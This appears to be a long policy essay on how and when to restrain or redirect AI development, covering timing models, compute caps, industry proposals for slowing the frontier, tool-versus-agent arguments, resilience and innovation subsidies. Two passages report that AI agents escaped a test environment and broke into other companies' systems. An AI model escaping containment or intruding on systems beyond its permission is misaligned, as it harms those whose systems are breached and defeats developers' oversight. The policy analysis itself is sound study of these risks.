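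Tools change the required cut by changing h. If a tools-only policy led to medicines that prevented a fifth of all deaths, the ordinary person's h would fall to 0.6%, and the required cut would fall from 0.60 to 0.48 points. But if narrow biological systems helped people make weapons and raised the yearly existential risk from 0.1% to 0.3%, the required cut for civilisation would rise from 0.08 to 0.24 points. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that biological risk will rise significantly as AI spreads the relevant skills. So a steering policy lowers the required cut only if it favours the right tools, such as medicine and defences against pandemics. It could raise the required cut if it approved systems merely because they were narrow.

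### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people who already exist, leaving future generations aside. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually be fatal without it.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

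The 97% figure means only that, under these assumptions, a risk that high would be no worse than never having superintelligence. It is not an argument against waiting for a safer launch. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, the best delay is usually between zero and nine years. It is longest when safety improves rather slowly. If safety improves fast, a short wait is enough, and if it hardly improves at all, people die during the wait for very little gain.

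The model's results depend heavily on the annual death rate during the wait. Bostrom uses 2.5%, because people have an average of 40 years left to live. Carlsmith thinks this is too high. For each rate, the table uses the formula above to give the cut in AI risk, in percentage points, that would justify waiting one more year.

| AI risk if launched now | Civilisation's survival only (0.1% a year) | Carlsmith's death rate (0.75%) | Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) |
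|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 2.05 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.38 | 1.28 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

Carlsmith's rate fits better for a delay of a few years. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths next year instead of 60 million. Most people alive today are fairly young and would die some decades from now, so Bostrom's rate becomes more realistic only for a very long delay. In the table, a higher starting risk also makes waiting easier to justify, because people who would probably die in the launch have less to lose by delaying it.

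For many cases, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it, because researchers would learn most once they had the actual system to test. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, after which progress would slow. This plan conflicts directly with the case for stopping first. An early halt is easier to verify, but it would leave safety researchers with only weaker systems to study. Pausing later would let them study AGI itself, though governments would by then have to control a dangerous system that already exists.

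Tools could also change Bostrom's answer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he suggests, they might prefer to wait 50 years for AGI. They would face five years at today's death rate and 45 years at roughly a tenth of it, which carries about the same risk of death as waiting nine and a half years at today's rate. He doubts that near-AGI systems would bring such a change quickly, because new treatments need clinical trials and must then reach patients worldwide.

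Bostrom's choice to count only the interests of people alive today has drawn strong criticism. The mathematician Haggstrom, who at 58 is one of those people, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush and calls that position "abhorrent". Carlsmith regards leaving out future people as a glaring moral omission. Bostrom does not claim to have settled which timeline is best overall. According to a note at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, other important factors would have to be considered first. The paper is therefore most useful as an estimate of what people alive today would lose from delay, and on that narrower question the lower death rate supports a longer wait than he recommends.

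### How long restraint could last

Better algorithms would weaken even an effective limit on chips over time, as Aguirre concedes about his own caps. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who has paused would need 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, to catch up. A developer with a hundredth would need about 53 months.

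The estimate's 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months per halving, so the actor with a tenth of the compute might need from 17 to 47 months. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement each year, which gives 25 months, but they take that rate from the same 2024 study, so the result's agreement with the estimate isn't independent evidence. AI now does much more of AI research than it did when that study appeared, which may have sped up progress, but a pause that left researchers with fewer chips for experiments would probably slow it down.

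The same trend threatens the treaty's exemption for small clusters. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, in a little over four years a week's training on 16 chips would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The coalition would have to either keep lowering its limits until it was monitoring home computers or stop research into better algorithms, and Scher's team proposes the second.

Carlsmith thinks that a compute agreement among many countries, with limits that tighten over time, could reliably hold for at least a few years, but he is much more doubtful that it could hold for decades. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which depends on making people more intelligent by biological means, because he expects that to take more than ten years. He would use a shorter pause to get AI systems to do alignment research. Scher's team considers that an irresponsible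 gamble, since early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Anyone who agrees with them needs a long halt, and therefore an effective ban on research.

Steering might shorten the time available, because a policy that supports tools keeps chips in use and AI researchers employed. Some of what those researchers learn about training a good narrow system could help others train a general one. To prevent this, the treaty permits only applied research that does not advance general capabilities, but researchers may not know in advance which discoveries will do so.

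### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter and Amodei's plan

AI companies began to discuss restraint publicly in the summer of 2026. In June, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

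A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of the text. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

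The letter's signatories ask for the means to slow AI development in case that becomes necessary, but they do not call for a slowdown now. They are specifically concerned about AI that automates AI research. They do not propose that companies build some other kind of AI instead, so the letter is not an example of steering.

Verification tools could matter a great deal, depending on the kind of race. The Axios headline describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that countries may not be in that position. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Racing then lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if the rival races, but raises it from 10% to 50% if the rival waits. A country that accepted these numbers would have good reason to wait as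 long as it could see that its rival was waiting too, though a government that did not believe in the risk might race anyway.

In September, Amodei went further than the letter, publishing an essay that called for slower AI development and proposed a plan for regulating the industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that regulations do shape what companies build, but that the head of the company winning the race should not set the pace.

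The more detailed plan came at the end of November in Amodei's (2026) *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that the question was never just whether to build AI, but also how. By "how" he means safeguards, testing, careful training, the ability to look inside a model and a willingness to hold it back. An autonomous general system could satisfy all of these, so although his wording sounds like steering, his approach is closer to Carlsmith's stages than to Aguirre's tools.

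The plan's most distinctive rule is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days and is delaying the initial training of its own next model by at least six weeks. During the wait, the rule restricts only that use of the model. Afterward, the company can go ahead with the same kind of system, so the plan changes the speed of development much more than its direction.

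Carlsmith calculates that such a wait would be worthwhile for people now alive if it cut the risk from AI by 0.2 percentage points, even if it held back all progress for the full 90 days. Enforcing the wait would be harder than enforcing a limit on training, because inspectors would have to find out what a company's existing models were working on.

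## The case against choosing which systems may be built

Supporters of halting AI development, allowing it in stages, or building only tools disagree about how to restrain AI, but they all assume that governments can usefully influence what companies build. Some critics expect the forbidden systems to spread anyway, because agents outperform tools or because nobody can suppress a profitable technology. Others think governments should leave development mostly alone, because restricting it would make society less safe.

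### Why tools might lose to agents

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, makes the argument from performance in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He uses "tool" in Karnofsky's sense, for a system that leaves people to act on its answers. He thinks agents will outperform tools at acting and, less obviously, at learning and reasoning.

Keeping a person in charge of a system's actions slows it down and eventually makes it less accurate. Branwen's example is "advanced chess", in which players may consult a chess program. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the program and picked from its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing opening moves. Once a reviewer introduces more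 errors than they catch, a company can make its system both faster and more accurate by removing the reviewer.

Branwen offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can do whatever a tool does by choosing not to act, and it does better wherever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless. The proof doesn't establish how large the advantage is, or whether there is one, so most of the essay covers where a system gains by making choices.

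The smallest choices occur within a single calculation. A network can concentrate on the relevant parts of its input, a technique called attention. It can also spend longer on hard questions or look something up in an outside database. During training, a system can choose which examples to study next and how much to adjust itself after each error. It can also request new data, which can greatly reduce the number of tests it needs. Suppose a material fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a program has to locate the limit to within about one degree. It needs roughly a thousand tests if the temperatures are random, but only ten if it picks each temperature itself, starting at 500 and halving the range every time.

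A system can also help to design its successor, by searching for better network structures than engineers find by hand, and it can learn by experimenting. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which brought it to a professional's level. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that the human games had never reached. Experiments are even more useful for a robot arm, because a large set of random arm movements would probably include no successful grips, and a program trained only on those records would have no examples of success to learn from.

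Recent systems best support the claims about computation and experiment. Nearly every large language model is now built around attention. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and its written reasoning grew longer as it improved. Current products also search the web and run programs while working out an answer. Companies publish little about how they choose training data, so it is hard to judge how far models now choose what they train on.

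The evidence on design is mixed. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an assessment that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with substantial uncertainty". Taken literally, these figures imply that Anthropic would have made about 1.2 years' worth of progress without AI assistance, instead of two. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

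AI agents have done less well at open-ended research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that when they tested frontier agents, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on tasks without them. AI can therefore speed up the design of its successors considerably while people still supply much of the judgement.

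The best reply to Branwen is that most of the choices he lists involve no goal in the outside world. AlphaFold relies heavily on attention and is still passive, and AlphaGo did its experiments on a simulated board. Language models get most of their knowledge as a tool would, by predicting a fixed body of text. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many agents, "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". But he answers that people wrote much of the text in pursuit of goals, and he was struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict it.

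Developers can still gain many of these advantages while selling a system that waits for a person to act. Branwen's argument is therefore strong against a ban on trial-and-error training but weaker against limits on unsupervised action. His main argument against those limits is commercial, and he grants that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them will remain.

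### Whether people can refuse a profitable technology

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, think this pressure will defeat any rule. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) call the decision between agents and tools "a false choice". They point out that someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They expect any country that refuses AI to fall far behind.

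Barnett and colleagues' main historical evidence is that people tend to invent things as soon as they become possible. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and Barnett and colleagues infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train it first existed around 2020.

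Such coincidences show that an invention is hard to prevent, but not that people must use it. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although people could have pushed the carts themselves. He also complains that nothing could refute the theory, since its supporters can say that any technology people declined offered no decisive advantage.

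That complaint is fair unless someone judges the advantage separately from the outcome. Barnett and colleagues predict that restraint fails when a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military gains. The table compares that prediction with some well-known cases, and its last two columns give rough judgements of value. Several of the cases come from Anders Sandberg's survey of attempted bans in *Differential Technology Development*.

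| Technology | What happened | Commercial value | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries banned it, and the bans have largely held | Low | Low |
| Germline editing (genetic changes that descendants inherit) | Many countries prohibit it; a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, did it anyway in 2018 and went to prison | Possibly high, but slow to appear | Low for decades |
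| Nuclear power in the US | Regulation and public opposition held back construction for decades | High, but with substitutes | Low, apart from ships |
| Blinding lasers | A 1995 treaty protocol banned them before anyone used them in battle | None | Moderate |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine countries have them despite treaties | None | Very high |
| Strong encryption | US export controls failed in the 1990s | High | High |

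Cloning and germline editing are weak precedents for AI. Sandberg thinks the cloning bans held simply because few people wanted clones, and Barnett and colleagues add that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. Germline editing has more potential customers, since parents might pay to spare their children a disease, but it works on one embryo at a time and the results take years to show. An AI agent can earn money in its first week, and its owner can copy it at once. Militaries also want AI. Branwen notes that the US military had promised never to use fully autonomous drones, but that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterward.

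Nuclear power had much more commercial value. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that it would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it ended up supplying about a fifth. Barnett and colleagues explain that the country could manage without it because coal, oil, gas and dams did the same job at a similar price. This explanation helps supporters of steering. If people can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, they can restrain agents to the extent that tools are good substitutes for them. How well tools can replace agents depends on what tools can do and what they cost, and we can't infer it from a general law of history.

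Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AI in military value, and Barnett and colleagues consider them the true test. Governments failed to abolish them but did keep most countries from acquiring them, including many that could have built them. Sandberg credits this to political pressure, more than law, and to the difficulty of obtaining the materials. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce. Frontier AI needs large, visible data centres for now, but many people want it and no single authority controls it. A finished model is also a file, so it can be smuggled as easily as encryption software was.

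None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective, so the record gives little support to hopes of permanently banning a valuable kind of AI. It gives more support to hopes of delay, which Barnett and colleagues concede is possible and which is all Carlsmith wants from a tools-only world. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit adds that the determinists assume humanity will always be as bad at acting together as it is now, whereas he thinks the trend is towards more deliberate collective choice.

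### Whether to manage risk where people use AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject technological determinism but also oppose most restrictions on development. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet. The productivity gains from electric power took nearly 40 years to appear, because factories first had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, which would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate particular uses.

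Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a model is a poor place to stop misuse. A fraudster who wants to trick a company's staff by email might use AI to read public profiles and write a persuasive message to each person. Neither task is harmful in itself. Nothing in these requests shows whether the message is for marketing or fraud, so a developer who blocked them would block honest customers as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead improve email filters, browser security and staff training. They would screen purchases of dangerous materials to protect against biological weapons. These defences work whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none.

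They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's capacity to cope with harm and keep functioning. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on publishing models. Such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they reduce the number of suppliers. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the few permitted companies would have the deep access that safety researchers need, and those companies would gain power over everyone else.

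Narayanan and Kapoor prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what each system can access to having a person approve every action. Like Branwen, they expect that such a reviewer would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that the company would lose to a less careful competitor. On this view, a company can let an agent act alone and still keep control of it.

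The objection about concentrated power applies to some steering policies much more than others. A licence lets a few companies build systems that others are forbidden to build. Aguirre's hard caps ban the same systems for everyone, so no company gets exclusive use of them, although the agency that enforces the caps becomes very powerful. His top permitted tier, where developers need official approval before training, is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose.

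Some harm occurs before deployment, which is a more serious problem for their position. The OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 escaped from a test environment, so rules about products in use would not have covered them. The failure began at the developer, although stronger security at the other companies might have kept the agents out, as Narayanan and Kapoor would say. Their essay also leaves out military AI, where governments may be least willing to wait for reliable systems. They acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as publishing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control if somebody built one.

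In 2026 they continued to argue for resilience. Their May essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, answers a critic who thought AI's unpredictable new abilities justified restricting what companies release. They reply that governments can improve resilience without the power to impose such restrictions, but have been reluctant to invest in it. In November Kapoor and colleagues wrote that resilience "must become central" and that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

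They have also accepted one restriction on development. In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the historical pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a later note on Anthropic's automation figures, he argued that people need not check every task as long as the whole process keeps enough points for human oversight. A fully closed loop could remove those points, and he considers it a more important and tractable target for regulation than compute thresholds. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) had already supported preventing unmonitored self-improvement.

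A rule against closed loops would be a form of steering, since it would forbid one way of developing AI and allow the others. It would also address the danger that led Amodei to propose a waiting period. The remaining disagreement between Narayanan and Kapoor and supporters of steering is therefore mostly about products. Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies build general agents and regulate how people use them, whereas Aguirre would restrict many of those agents before anyone trained them.

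### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Established companies sometimes support regulation because it hurts their rivals more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, a December 2026 Axios article. The term means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

Sandberg's survey gives many examples of incumbents seeking restrictions on new products, often in the name of the public interest. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it, and American film and music companies backed bills against new recording devices. Safety rules can also protect incumbents without any bad intent, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion and 40% from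 one that earns $50 million.

Investors did not seem to think Amodei's plan would hurt Anthropic. Parekh reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. The rise is consistent with Sacks's accusation, but also with investors being relieved that the self-imposed delays were short. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence for either explanation.

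An interested party can still be right, so critics who make this charge should look at who would bear the costs. Amodei wants the law to cover frontier AI companies, so a small firm well behind them would escape most of it. A waiting period also slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up, whereas incumbents usually want the opposite from regulation. The charge is more convincing in the case of a challenger just reaching the frontier, which would have to pay the full cost of testing with far less revenue.

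Steering by type of system could even favour newcomers. Under Aguirre's liability rules, a start-up that sold a narrow tool for designing proteins would be exempt, while the largest companies would carry the full risk for their general agents. But those companies have the most lawyers and lobbyists, and they would fight hardest over the legal definition of autonomy. A definition that depended on a technical detail could exempt their agents but cover a competitor's.

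## The case for redirecting AI with money and incentives

A government can influence what AI companies build without forbidding anything, by making some kinds of system more profitable than others. It can fund research on specialised tools, promise to buy the results, or tax autonomous agents. Mistakes in the rules do less harm than they would under a ban. If a badly drafted definition misclassifies a start-up's product, the start-up pays a tax or misses a subsidy, but it can still sell the product.

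This approach draws on the economic theory of directed technical change, which starts from the idea that inventors work on what is profitable. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of air conditioners. While energy prices were stable, inventors made air conditioners cheaper to buy, and after oil prices rose, they made them more energy efficient.

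### Why a temporary subsidy can have a lasting effect

Acemoglu and colleagues modelled an economy that uses two inputs, one clean and one dirty, such as energy from wind and energy from coal. In each period, researchers choose which technology's existing machines to improve. They have reason to choose the technology that is ahead, because a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one, and because the input that the economy uses more offers a larger market. Prices have the opposite effect, because the less developed input is scarcer and sells for more.

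The balance depends on how easily customers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, ε, roughly the percentage by which the relative use of an input rises when its relative price falls by 1%. If C and D are the levels of clean and dirty technology, and research is equally likely to succeed in both, clean research is roughly (C/D)^k times as profitable as dirty research, where k = (1 − α)(ε − 1) and α is machines' share of the income from production. When ε is above 1, k is positive and research goes to the more advanced technology, which increases its lead.

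The formula is exact when k is 1, for example when α is 1/3 and ε is 2.5. Suppose that clean technology starts at 50 and dirty technology at 100, and that each period of research raises the chosen technology by 10%. Clean research earns half as much as dirty research, so everybody works on dirty technology, which rises to 110 and then 121 while clean technology stays at 50.

A subsidy that slightly more than doubles the profit from clean research reverses this. Clean technology now grows by 10% each period and dirty technology stands still. After four periods, the government needs to add only about 37% to clean profits. After eight, clean technology has reached 107, researchers prefer it without help, and the subsidy can end. Waiting makes the job harder:

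| Subsidy starts | Dirty level | Clean level | Minimum addition to clean profits at the start | Periods of subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 50 | 100% | 8 |
| After 5 periods | 161 | 50 | 222% | 13 |
| After 10 periods | 259 | 50 | 419% | 18 |

The switch also slows growth at first. With these numbers, output is proportional to the sum of the two levels, so it rises from 150 to 155 in the first period instead of 160. Growth eventually returns to 10%, but the economy remains about seven periods behind where it would have been with dirty research. Acemoglu and colleagues think this kind of loss is worth accepting because, in their basic model, an economy without any policy always destroys its environment.

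This optimistic result depends on clean inputs substituting easily for dirty ones. With α at a third, a temporary subsidy is enough only if ε is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good condition. Between 1 and 1.5, the subsidy still redirects research, but dirty production keeps growing because progress in the clean sector enriches the whole economy, so the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, the inputs are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. A temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on research in that case, and only an end to growth prevents disaster.

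Acemoglu and colleagues find that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a tax on pollution. The tax reduces today's damage, and the subsidy changes which technologies people will be able to use later. In one of their simulations, the tax had to start 40 times higher if the government used it without the subsidy.

### Evidence from fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They counted inventions that firms patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan, since few people pay for three patents on a trivial idea. The data covered 6,419 clean inventions, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 dirty ones, for parts of the internal combustion engine.

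Fuel prices often rise everywhere at once, along with other things that might affect research. The researchers therefore used the fact that countries tax fuel differently and firms sell in different places. They calculated a separate fuel price for each firm, giving more weight to countries where it had taken out more of its early patents. If the United States raised its fuel tax, this price rose more for a firm with most of its early patents there than for one with most of them in Germany. They followed 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

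A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A firm with a 10% larger stock of clean patents later filed about 3% more of them, and the figure for dirty patents was more than 5%. A firm also filed 2.7% more clean patents when other firms had 10% more of them in the countries where its inventors worked.

Aghion and colleagues then simulated the following decades. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the stock of clean knowledge didn't overtake the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise brought the date forward to 2020. The same rise achieved much less when they removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, so the influence that had kept firms working on combustion engines also helped clean research once it was under way.

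The effect on clean patents is less certain than these figures suggest. It was small and statistically insignificant under one standard alternative method, and when the researchers used fuel taxes instead of prices, a 10% higher tax was associated with only about 4% more clean patents. The influence of past research is more robust. Other studies also support the general theory, and *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics* (2022), a review of the field, reports ample evidence that innovation responds to energy prices.

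Government spending on cleaner transport research had less encouraging results. It had no significant effect on clean patents, but it was associated with more patents for fuel-efficient combustion engines, which Aghion and colleagues call "grey". They explain that most of the money was meant for efficiency. The result therefore doesn't show that research subsidies fail, but it does show how easily public money can improve the existing technology instead of its replacement.

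Funding to make general AI agents safer would be grey spending of this kind. It could prevent accidents with products people already use. But companies may give safer agents more work, just as people drive more when efficient engines make driving cheaper.

### What does not carry over to AI

A government can reward work on batteries without paying for work on pistons, because improving one does little for the other. The uses of a general AI model can't be separated this way, since the same model can screen possible drugs, write fraudulent emails and run an office without supervision. A grant for "AI in science" may pay for training that improves all three, and a tax on computing power makes drug research more expensive along with everything else.

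Incentives would have to apply to the parts of a product that do differ, such as a narrow set of training data or a scaffold that waits for a person's approval. Governments could pay for more scientific databases like the public collection of protein structures used to train AlphaFold, but a company could also add a new database to a general model's training data.

Tools and agents may also be complements. An agent that can call on AlphaFold becomes more useful whenever AlphaFold improves. For such jobs, a subsidy for tools is partly a subsidy for agents, and there is little reason to expect a lasting shift under Acemoglu and colleagues' model. For other jobs, tools and agents compete. A hospital that buys a good scheduling program has less need for a scheduling agent. Subsidies for tools are therefore most promising in fields where a specialised product can do the whole job.

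The larger difference is that halving the number of petrol cars roughly halves their pollution, whereas a single autonomous system that escaped human control might be enough for a catastrophe. In the numerical example above, dirty production falls by only about 19% over the eight periods of subsidy. This is a good result for pollution, because production would otherwise have more than doubled, but it would be a poor result for a system that nobody should build at all. Incentives suit harms that grow with use, such as fraud or job losses, much better than they suit the risk of losing control. For that risk, Aguirre combines liability with hard caps.

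Timing is also a problem. Car firms changed their patenting within about a year of a price change, but in the simulation with a 40% price rise, the stock of clean patents still took 15 years to overtake the dirty stock. AI companies have released several generations of general models in five years. By the time a subsidy made tools more attractive to develop than general models, someone might already have built the system the subsidy was meant to prevent.

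More encouragingly for AI, firms in the car study responded to prices in the countries where they expected to sell, wherever they had their headquarters. A large economy that taxed the use of autonomous agents could therefore influence foreign developers without a treaty. It would have much less influence over armed forces, or over companies that sell mainly in their home countries.

### Technology that complements workers

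The economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) apply similar reasoning to jobs in *Steering Technological Progress*. Unlike Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize, they reject the idea that progress follows a fixed course. In their 2022 slides on this work, they write that it is "(for now, at least) driven by human decisions".

Korinek and Stiglitz ask which innovations are good for workers, and consider three factors. The first is whether an invention complements labour, making an hour of human work more valuable, or replaces it. The second is labour's share of the income from making a product, since cheaper production helps workers more where that share is larger. The third is how much the affected workers earn, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. The 2021 draft of *Steering Technological Progress* gives the example of an intelligent assistant that makes its user more productive.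 To encourage such inventions, the 2020 draft considers measures ranging from nudges to taxes and subsidies on innovation.

A government could instead let companies choose the most productive technology, then tax the winners and compensate everyone else. Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable when the social safety net is less efficient. Suppose one invention adds $100 to the incomes of business owners and another adds $80 to the wages of low-paid workers. The workers are better off with the first invention if the government can tax away the $100 and deliver $90 of it to them, but with the second if waste and tax avoidance leave only $70.

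As AI lowers the value of human work, steering becomes more worthwhile at first, but less so beyond some point. If the second invention added only $20 to wages, even the wasteful transfer would be better. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore want policy to shift towards redistribution as labour loses its value, and innovation to focus more on human well-being than on productivity. The 2025 version of *Steering Technological Progress* summarises this as steering technology in the short term while building new systems for the long term.

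Their aim overlaps only partly with safety. Autonomy matters for both, but a driverless car replaces drivers and is unlikely to seize power. A superhuman adviser could raise its users' wages while giving them dangerous advice, and a subsidy for AI that helps workers could fund it. A government with both aims would do better to tax AI that operates without supervision than to reward everything that raises wages.

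### Protective technology first

Differential technology development is older than the current debate about AI. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Bostrom's main concern is human survival, and he wants technology to protect against threats to it, including natural ones.

Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and colleagues (2024) developed this into an approach for governments, which they now call risk-sensitive innovation. They start from climate policy, where governments reduced the danger from one group of technologies partly by advancing another. They recommend that governments study how technologies affect each other's risks, then favour safety technologies, defensive technologies and low-risk substitutes. For AI agents, these might be software that reliably halts an agent, bank security that blocks its attempts at fraud, and a specialised tool that does the agent's job.

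The order in which technologies arrive can matter even if all of them arrive eventually. Suppose AI will enable amateurs to design a dangerous virus five years from now, but a system for detecting new outbreaks quickly will not be ready for seven. The world would then be exposed for two years. A government could close the gap by delaying the first technology by two years or speeding up the second by the same amount. Speeding up detection does not require anybody to obey a ban, which is a considerable advantage if rival countries do not trust each other.

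Nielsen sees the market as part of the problem, and describes the task as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including the market, with differential technological development. Companies have little reason to pursue such development on their own. An outbreak detector protects people who never pay for it, so its maker earns only a fraction of its value, while the maker of a personal agent can charge every user.

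Narrow work can turn out to advance general AI, which is a problem for funders as well as for the draft treaty's exemption for applied research. In 2017, for example, research on machine translation produced the transformer, the attention-based design that companies later used for general language models. Translation would have looked like a safe field to fund at the time.

Supporters of defensive acceleration, often shortened to def/acc or d/acc, want faster progress on technologies that help defenders more than attackers. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, first proposed the idea. It has much in common with the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it appeals to people who fear that a powerful regulator would itself be a danger.

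Many defensive technologies also help attackers. AI that finds security flaws in Linux helps programmers repair them, but it also helps criminals break into computers where the flaws have not yet been repaired. Funding therefore does more good if it pays for the whole defence, including the people who check and install repairs, or gives defenders earlier access to the AI. *Beyond Defensive Technology* raises the possibility of technologies that work only when used for defence. A software repair comes close, because it is of little use for breaking in once everyone has installed it.

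Defensive acceleration leaves the general agents largely unchanged. It may even encourage developers to build more capable ones, if defenders need them to keep up with attackers. It therefore helps most against misuse and accidents of a familiar scale, and less against a system that can outwit the people defending against it.

### How large the incentives would have to be

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a subsidy works by changing relative profits, so its size matters only in comparison with what companies can already earn. Suppose developers expect research on general agents to earn $40 billion a year and research on specialised tools to earn $10 billion. A public fund that adds $1 billion to the profits from tools closes a thirtieth of the gap. Most developers will carry on as before, and if the market for agents keeps growing, the same fund will achieve less each year.

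Small funds can still pay for work that companies would not do at any realistic level of profit. One candidate is the research at LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is developing Scientist AI. Public money can also lead companies to build tools instead of agents where tools are already nearly as profitable. Governments could promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, such as a program that designs vaccines but cannot act on its own. They would pay only for success, and a developer would have a customer before starting work.

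A government would probably need a tax to redirect most of the industry. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that taxing the profits of the dirty sector redirects research just as well as subsidising the clean one. In the example, a 50% tax on profits from agents would leave developers with $20 billion and raise another $20 billion. Half of that revenue could lift profits from tools to $20 billion too. The revenue would shrink as research moved to tools, but so would the subsidy needed.

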